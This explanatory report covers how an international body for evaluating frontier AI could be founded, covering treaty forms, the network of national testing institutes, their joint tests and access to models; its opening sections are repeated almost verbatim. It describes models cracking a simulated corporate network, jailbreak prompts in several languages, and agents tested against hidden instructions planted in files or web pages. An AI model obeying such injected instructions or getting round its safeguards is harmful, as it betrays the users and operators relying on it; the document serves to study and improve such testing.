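# How an international body to evaluate frontier AI could be founded

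## What an international evaluation body would do and what legal forms it could take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Evaluation means systematically testing what these models can do, how they tend to behave, and how well their safeguards (anything a developer adds to prevent misuse) work. Developers test their own models, and some governments have set up national institutes to test them, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the British institute's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Scientists, governments and AI companies have proposed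 moving part of this work to an international body.

A test that the British institute published in December 2026 gives an idea of the work. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company with commercial research to protect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login. It must obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems. The testers state that goal and give no other guidance. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

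The score has to be read alongside the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers had planned. So the result is good evidence of what the models can do unaided against that network, but much weaker evidence of what they could do against a real company with a security team. Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each attempt may use. For its shorter cyber tasks, the institute caps this at 2.5 million. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the cap understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that it can compare results over time.

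### Why testing by one country or one company leaves gaps

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can use an AI product from another country, and that misuse or an accident in one country can harm others. National rules may therefore fail to protect even the state that makes them. The problem is worst with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In internal tests in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. The institute says that open-weight models may match the Zero Energy result in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026). An international evaluator could not recall a downloaded model, but it could warn other countries in the months before open-weight models with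 the same capabilities are released.

Expertise is scarce too. Fakti.bg reports that human experts spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. The institute's collection of shorter cyber tasks has only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and few records of how long people actually took on those six. A country starting from nothing is unlikely to be able to build its own hard tests and keep replacing them when even a specialised institute runs short.

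CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also tests Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluators called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), which gives readers in Beijing an obvious reason to discount the findings.

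A finding can be right even if the evaluator's motives are in doubt, and some of CAISI's later results were unfavorable to US models. In 2026 NIST put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading US models, but found it more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation included one of CAISI's own tests, which it had kept private so that no developer could train a model on it. That secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. A neutral body could hold such a test on everyone's behalf.

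Companies have their own interest in how AI is evaluated. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses private bodies that would evaluate AI independently, warns that companies are already signing agreements with evaluators they chose themselves, before anyone has settled what access such evaluators need or who should fund them.

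### Six functions in rising order of authority

Sharing research requires the least authority. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and exchange findings, which gives neither institute power over anyone. Agreeing on methods requires a little more authority, because a member may have to change how many attempts it gives a model, how large a budget it allows, or whether it tests with safeguards on. NIST has announced that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, has published a list of key practices and open questions of this sort.

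To run tests, the body needs staff, computers, secure premises and access to models that belong to private companies. It can do this without any legal power if the developers consent, but they can later withdraw their consent.

Certification declares that a model, a developer or a country meets a standard, so that others can act on a test result. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, summarise a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries. Each state would run its own regulator, and member states would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and products containing their AI. Foreign inspectors would mostly stay out of company laboratories. This would protect trade secrets but make the plan rely heavily on the honesty of national regulators, which I think is unavoidable with this design.

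## What an international evaluation body would do and what legal forms it could take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Evaluation is the systematic testing of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards (anything a developer adds to prevent misuse) work. Developers test their own models, and some governments have set up national institutes to test them, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the British institute's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Scientists, governments and AI companies have proposed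 moving part of this work to an international body.

A test that the British institute published in December 2026 illustrates the work. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company with commercial research to protect. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login. It must obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems. The testers give it only that goal. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

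Interpreting the score requires knowing the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers had planned. So the result is good evidence of what the models can do unaided against that network, but much weaker evidence of what they could do against a real company with a security team. Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each attempt may use. The institute caps this at 2.5 million for its shorter cyber tasks. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the cap understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time.

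### Why testing by one country or one company leaves gaps

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use an AI product from another country, and that misuse or an accident in one country can harm others. National rules may therefore fail to protect even the state that makes them. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In internal tests in 2025, the AI Security Institute found such models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and its later tests showed a smaller gap. The institute says open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to the Zero Energy result in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026). An international evaluator could not recall a downloaded model either, but it could warn other countries in the months before such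 a model is released.

Expertise is scarce too. Fakti.bg reports that human experts spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved on the first attempt. In May 2026, only six of the institute's shorter cyber tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and there was little data on how long real people took to complete those six. If a specialised institute runs short of hard tests, a country starting from nothing is unlikely to be able to build its own and keep replacing them.

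CAISI tests Chinese models but belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluators called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). That wording gives readers in Beijing a reason to discount the findings.

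Doubts about an evaluator's motives do not make its findings wrong, and some of CAISI's later results favor a Chinese model. In 2026 NIST put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading US models, but found it more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. One of the tests was CAISI's own, which it kept private so that models would not be trained on it. That secrecy also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. A body that both the United States and China trusted could hold such a test for everyone.

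*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses organisations that would evaluate AI independently of its makers. It warns that companies are already rushing into agreements with evaluators they choose themselves, while much of the knowledge needed to design such organisations does not yet exist.

### Six functions in rising order of authority

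Sharing research requires the least authority. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to exchange findings and work together on best practice in evaluation. Agreeing on methods requires a little more authority, because a member may have to change how many attempts it gives a model, how large a budget it allows, or whether it leaves the model's safeguards on. According to NIST, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, has published a list of key practices and open questions.

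To run tests, the body would need staff, computers, secure premises and access to models that belong to private companies. It could do this without any legal power if the developers consented, but they could later withdraw their consent.

A certifier declares that a model, a developer or a country meets a standard, so that others can act on a test result. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) summarises a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries. Each state would run its own regulator. Uncertified countries would face trade barriers, as would countries whose supply chains include AI from them. Foreign inspectors would mostly stay out of company laboratories, which would protect trade secrets. The drawback is that the plan relies heavily on the honesty and skill of national regulators.

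Verification means checking that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do. Ho and colleagues rank the options by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive option is for an organisation to examine whether each state has adopted the right rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, as the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping do. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

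The last function is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which some action is required. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), heads of government and ministers asked UN members to explore an institution with this power. A call to convene would have more authority than an invitation only if states had a duty to attend and had accepted in advance whose measurement determines that a model has crossed the threshold.

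### Four legal forms

Much of the difference between the possible forms is in legal personality, which is the body's capacity to sign contracts, hold property, employ staff and sue or be sued in its own name.

In a network under a memorandum of understanding, the participants sign a short document that sets out how they will cooperate, and each keeps using its own people and money. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) describes a memorandum as a less formal international instrument, often for technical matters, that does not require ratification. However, a written agreement between states is a treaty if they intended it to create legal rights and duties under international law, whatever they called it.

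A private-law association or company gets its legal personality from the domestic law of its host country. Its founders write statutes, appoint a board and complete whatever registration that country requires. Governments, institutes, universities and companies can all be members. The body can hire testers and sign access contracts with developers, but it has no more authority over a state than any other association or company.

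An existing organisation's governing body can decide to create a programme within the organisation. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI this way in 2025, through resolution 79/325. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a separate body that China has proposed, cites the resolution among its sources. The programme uses its host's legal personality, premises and staff rules. It also inherits its host's membership and politics, so members with little interest in the work may have a say over its budget.

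States create a treaty organisation through a binding agreement. The treaty can give the organisation legal personality, its own governing bodies and powers over its members, including a power to inspect. Treaties do not usually bind companies directly, so if the treaty provides for inspectors to have access to a developer's models, the state where that developer operates generally has to secure the access through its own law.

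### How states make a treaty

Negotiators first agree on a treaty text and adopt it. At a conference convened for the purpose, adoption by default requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting. Representatives then sign. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state, although the United Nations notes that it creates a duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's consent to be bound. The interval before it gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The state then deposits its ratification with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

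A treaty begins to bind its parties when it enters into force. Negotiators commonly make this depend on a set number of ratifications, and some treaties also require ratification by certain kinds of states. If the treaty doesn't specify a condition, the default is that every negotiating state must consent first. Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would let either country prevent an evaluation body from starting, but if neither is required to ratify, the body may start without any authority over the models it was created to test.

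A treaty can take years to enter into force after it is adopted. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies these rules, took more than ten years, entering into force in January 1980. By comparison, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

States can start sooner by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, or by setting up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff and builds facilities in the meantime. They can also begin with a framework treaty of general aims and add protocols with specific duties later, as they did for the ozone layer with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. That arrangement would suit capability thresholds, which will need revising. Unless a treaty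 provides otherwise, amending it requires the consent of all its parties, so a threshold fixed in the main text could remain in force after the models it described have been replaced.

The table sets the four forms against the six functions.

| Function | Network under a memorandum | Private-law association or company | Programme inside an existing organisation | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
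| Share research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agree methods | Yes, as shared practice | Yes, as voluntary standards | Yes, usually as recommendations | Yes, binding if the treaty so provides |
| Run tests | Through members' own laboratories | Yes, by contract with developers | If the host's mandate and budget allow | Yes, and members can owe it access |
| Certify | Each member for itself | Yes, but no state has to accept the certificate | If the host's members agree | Yes, and members can owe acceptance |
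| Verify compliance | No, beyond voluntary reporting | Only for parties that sign a contract | Only within the host's existing powers | Yes |
| Convene states at a threshold | By invitation | By invitation | Through the host's own meetings | Yes, as a duty |
| **Main lack** | Staff, property and contracts of its own | Authority over states | Control of its mandate and money | Speed |

### Two early maps of the options

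Two works published in 2023 surveyed possible international AI institutions. In one, Ho and colleagues, some of them employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Its weak points are the limited research available and political pressure. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It would have to keep up with the technology and persuade states to join. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced models, but could also spread dangerous ones. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, would do large-scale research. It would need access to developers' models and would have to avoid drawing too many safety researchers away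 from those developers.

None of the four institutions is specifically an evaluation body. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" assigns audits, evaluations and certificates to the Governance Organization, as part of compliance monitoring, and the science of evaluating models to the Safety Project. Anyone founding an evaluator today has to decide whether to combine those two jobs. The paper is also dated. Its table of existing international efforts lists nothing under safety research or compliance monitoring, and it describes Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into the AI Security Institute, as only a proposal.

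Maas and Villalobos survey the field more broadly, sorting 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. Four of these roughly match those of Ho and colleagues, and the other three cover political consensus-building, enforcement and emergency response. The review also collects 35 precedents that writers on AI often cite and 24 that they mostly overlook. These totals show where writers have focused but don't measure which designs work, and Maas and Villalobos name effectiveness as a subject for further research.

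The objections Maas and Villalobos gather are more useful to a founder than their totals. One critic notes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, so a copy of it for AI might come too early. Others point to the IAEA, which began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained its strongest verification powers only in 1997. A later survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), raises the possibility that many overlapping institutions will govern AI, rather than a single body. Maas and Villalobos also caution that states now often prefer extending existing rules and institutions to creating new ones, and that US policy has been shifting from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. Both trends favour a memorandum or a programme inside an existing organisation over a new treaty.

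## The existing network of national testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest existing equivalent to an international evaluation body. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Members take part through their national institutes or, if they have none, another government office. Anyone proposing a new body has to show that it could do something these ten members cannot do together, or could not easily start doing.

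### From Seoul to San Diego

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, leaders representing ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The statement lists steps the signatories might take, such as exchanging tests and sharing information about models, but does not commit them to any. The Network launched in San Francisco six months later with slightly different members. Kenya was added, and two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, did not join. France is a member in its own right, alongside the EU.

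The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, describes itself as a "forum" in its founding document, a short mission statement. The statement lists four priorities: research, best practice in testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Each begins with "We plan" and is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which suggests that the members did not intend to make a treaty. The statement provides for no secretariat, common budget, voting rule or procedure for admitting members, and it does not require members to stay, contribute money or share results.

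When the Network launched, its members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). Three think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and The Future Society, had already published recommendations on the Network's design in 2024. The US institute became the first chair.

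At the launch, individual governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia about $1.4 million a year, and the Knight Foundation $3 million. The total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money. NIST listed no funding for running the Network itself.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and removed "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became Network Coordinator. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that NIST had also dropped "safety" when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI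 earlier in 2025. The order of events suggests that American priorities influenced the Network's new name.

The network's members describe its purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". The American agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its participation aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In 2024 the network had set out to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm. The members could shift from that aim to measurement science at a working meeting because they had no treaty to amend.

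### Three joint testing exercises

The members have published the results of three exercises. All three were meant mainly to improve testing methods, so the scores matter less than the reasons testers disagreed.

| | Pilot, October–November 2024 | Second exercise, early 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK (multilingual part) | The same nine |
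| **Models tested** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models on cyber tasks |
| **Languages** | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tests |
| **Material** | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; separate cyber tests | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |
| **Widest disagreement** | 9.4 points between two institutes | 18.9% of answers, between human and AI graders | 41% of tasks, between human and AI graders |

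In the pilot, three institutes tested an open-weight model from Meta to find out whether they would get the same results, using benchmarks they knew were too easy for it. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%, although all three had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read transcripts together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They traced the gap to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the fix. The British and American results still differed slightly, even allowing for their stated margins of error.

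The institutes' scores on a reading test differed in a way that debugging could not fix. The model had to answer questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable, and the institutes reported an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision P (how much of what the model gives is right) and recall R (how much of the right answer it gives), or 2PR/(P + R). The American team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining their instructions. The other two had used basic instructions, with four examples in Singapore's case and none in Britain's. All three scores are valid, but a model usually does better when testers try to get its best performance than when they give it a plain request. To get one number, the institutes would have had to agree in advance which of these to measure.

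In the later exercises, Singapore instead ran most of the tests centrally, while other members translated the material and graded the answers. This made good use of the nine participants' languages but gave less evidence on whether separate laboratories get consistent results, which is what a formal interlaboratory comparison measures.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. An AI model graded each answer, and native speakers graded it again. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, and jailbreaking was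 the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the best-performing other language scored higher than English, by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other.

The AI grader was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. When they disagreed, it was usually because the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the AI grader had given it credit for the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The AI grader accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader thought it was detailed enough to encourage the test.

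Differences in national law caused some of the trouble. Canadian graders found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A body testing models for many countries will keep encountering cases like this, since whether an answer is harmful can depend on a country's laws.

For the third exercise, the members moved from chat to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but the agent came across a hidden instruction in a file or web page, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of messages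 when one contained a password. Averaged across languages, the larger model passed 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%.

Those pass rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, or if it couldn't work the tools in a vague or risky one. Execution failures on innocent tasks were common (about 30% in English). Poor ability could also make a model look safer. Canadian graders found that the smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following any instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more competent in it. A single score that mixes ability with caution would hide this, so Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of scenario.

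Grading also got harder. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Having learned from the previous round, the members used two AI graders instead of one and kept the AI grades out of the main grading sheet so that human graders would not copy them.

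A second strand, led by Britain, dealt with cyber tasks. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each began from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit added almost nothing. Seah and colleagues warned that the result for the token limit may not hold for more capable models, and the British institute's later cyber tests suggest the same.

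Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than several of the settings. A search for error messages found possible faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, 4 of the 10 attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py". The published report is also inconsistent. Its detailed analysis finds that Model E did worse when its output was more random, but its summary attributes this to Model F. A permanent staff might have caught both errors, though large testing organisations make such mistakes too.

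The United States helped lead the pilot, but Seah and colleagues and Vij and colleagues do not list it among their participants. It remained in the Network, and the Australian Government names it among those at the July 2025 meeting. The third exercise also used CAISI's version of one cyber benchmark, which shows that a member of a voluntary network can skip the joint work and still influence the methods.

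### What the members have agreed about testing

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, disclose their methods so that others can repeat the work, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. Evaluators should check quality even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty and state the main findings in language that policymakers can follow.

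Much of this is ordinary scientific good practice, but some addresses problems the members had met themselves. If the three pilot teams had first agreed on whether to measure best or ordinary performance, they would have expected or avoided the gap on the reading test. The consensus doesn't specify which to measure, and a country can't compare two institutes' results unless both chose the same one.

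The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should do first when time and money are limited
- how much they should publish, when details of a method could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a product with tools and filters, and not just the model inside it

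Three members have since offered answers, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as biological, chemical or cyber test data. Singapore's discusses how to build realistic tests of whole systems. These are the views of individual institutes, and nobody has yet turned them into common rules.

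The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guide builds openly on a NIST draft, which suggests that American influence on the methods has outlasted the American chairmanship. It is written for third-party evaluators who use benchmarks built by others. It concentrates on automated tests, in which software or another AI model does the grading, and most of these tests measure capability.

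The guide advises evaluators to divide test questions into three separate groups. They use perhaps two to five questions to get a feel for the model's behaviour and roughly 70% to 80% to refine prompts and settings, and they keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final run. An evaluator who refines prompts on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. The guide calls this one of the most common and most serious mistakes in the field.

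Evaluators comparing models should score them all the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find each model's best performance. They should record whether a model's safeguards were on and which company hosted it, since the same model can perform differently on different services. They should also check AI graders against human graders on a sample of answers, and look for signs that a model has cheated or has noticed that it is being tested.

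The guide leaves out most of the evaluations that governments worry about. It does not cover:

- agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift, or how much a model helps a person do something compared with, say, an internet search
- expert assessment of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
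- building new tests
- interpreting results

The last omission is surprising because a shared approach to interpreting tests was one of the four priorities of 2024. Two institutes could follow the guide exactly, get the same score and still disagree when advising their governments on whether the model is dangerous. The members plan to deal with agents next. Starting with the simplest kind of test was a reasonable way to get ten governments to agree, but there are already tests of a kind that the guide leaves to other documents, such as the Zero Energy cyber test, which uses a simulated company network.

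### Budgets, powers and agreements between pairs of members

The Network's members have equal standing but very unequal capacity. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the best-funded agency of its kind. The article puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million. On these figures, the British budget is more than six times the American one even before converting pounds to dollars, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. Australia, a founding member of the Network, ran cyber tests in 2025 without an institute of its own, and its government was still setting one up in May 2026.

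The British institute's funding does not come with legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. CAISI's published role in the Network is likewise to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require access to general-purpose models for evaluation, but the other members do not gain that power through the Network.

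Members do some of their closest work in pairs. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, published days after the Network's launch, Hersey (2024) counted a joint British and American test of an Anthropic model among the first real signs of collaboration. That model was proprietary, whereas the Network was using a freely downloadable one at the time.

The memorandum of understanding that Britain and Australia signed in May 2026 covers joint research, support for the Network and the exchange of findings, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from the British technology ministry (DSIT), also mentions possible staff exchanges. Australia and Canada have a similar memorandum. For a new institute,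 such an agreement may be more useful than a seat at a ten-member meeting, because the institute can borrow experienced staff.

The British partnership with Canada goes further. The two governments first agreed in 2024 to exchange staff and share computing resources, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer sets three priorities: security standards that each country can recognise, more information-sharing, and regular technical exchanges. Sensitive reporting may pass through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments will still only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

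The Five Eyes clause shows why governments make these agreements in addition to the Network. Six of the Network's ten members (the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside that alliance, and governments are reluctant to describe a working cyber attack to a large group. Agreements between two countries can also include states outside the Network. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain wants to work with Germany, which is not itself a member, as well as France and Canada. The drawback is that the most useful information may circulate among a few close allies, while the Network gets only what is safe to share with all its members.

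### How far a network can go

The best argument for the Network is how quickly it started. Its members stated their ambition in Seoul and met as a working group in San Francisco six months later, with their first joint test already finished. No parliament had to ratify anything. The work was also cheap, because each member contributed people it already employed. This arrangement suits some tasks better than a central laboratory would. Kenya wrote a set of fraud tasks for the third exercise, and native speakers across the member institutes caught errors that an AI grader missed.

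Relying on contributions makes the work fragile, however. Singapore took part in all three exercises, ran most of the tests in the two larger ones and wrote the grading guides. If its government lost interest, no common staff could take over and no common fund could pay a replacement. Translation quality varied between languages, the multilingual results rest mostly on single runs, and many languages had few graders. Money could reduce all of these problems. The Network has also been slow to publish guidance. Its guide came out a year after the exercise on agents and does not cover them.

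In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes strengthening the institutes' work and linking it to the UN's scientific panel on AI. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that decisions about what to measure would then reflect a more global understanding of responsible AI. The link would bring in countries that the network's ten members do not represent. But the panel assesses evidence, so the link would not by itself provide testers, computers or models.

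Of these limits, the lack of access to models is the hardest to overcome by voluntary effort. Every model the Network has named in its joint exercises was available for anyone to download. To test unreleased models, each member depends on its own arrangements with developers and on those developers' home governments. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. Britain was the Network's coordinator at the time, but the Network's mission statement gave it no right to object. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that British testing of the latest models was under way again the next month.

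## How an international evaluator would get access to the models

Like the Network's members, an international evaluator would depend on developers and their home governments for access to unreleased models. The value of its results would depend on how much access they gave it.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

The weakest form of access is the public interface that every customer uses. It shows an evaluator what an ordinary user can get the model to do, but only after release. When the model fails at a dangerous task, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that caps on requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

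Before release, a developer can instead give evaluators an interface with the safeguards removed. It supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switches off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A failed attempt is then better evidence of what the model can't do. Evaluators learn more if they can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Even then, repeated failures don't prove that the model can't do a task, because someone may find a better prompt.

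Rare behaviour is also hard to catch by asking questions. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tries (roughly 3 divided by the probability) for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer reveals log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for wordings it thought to check.

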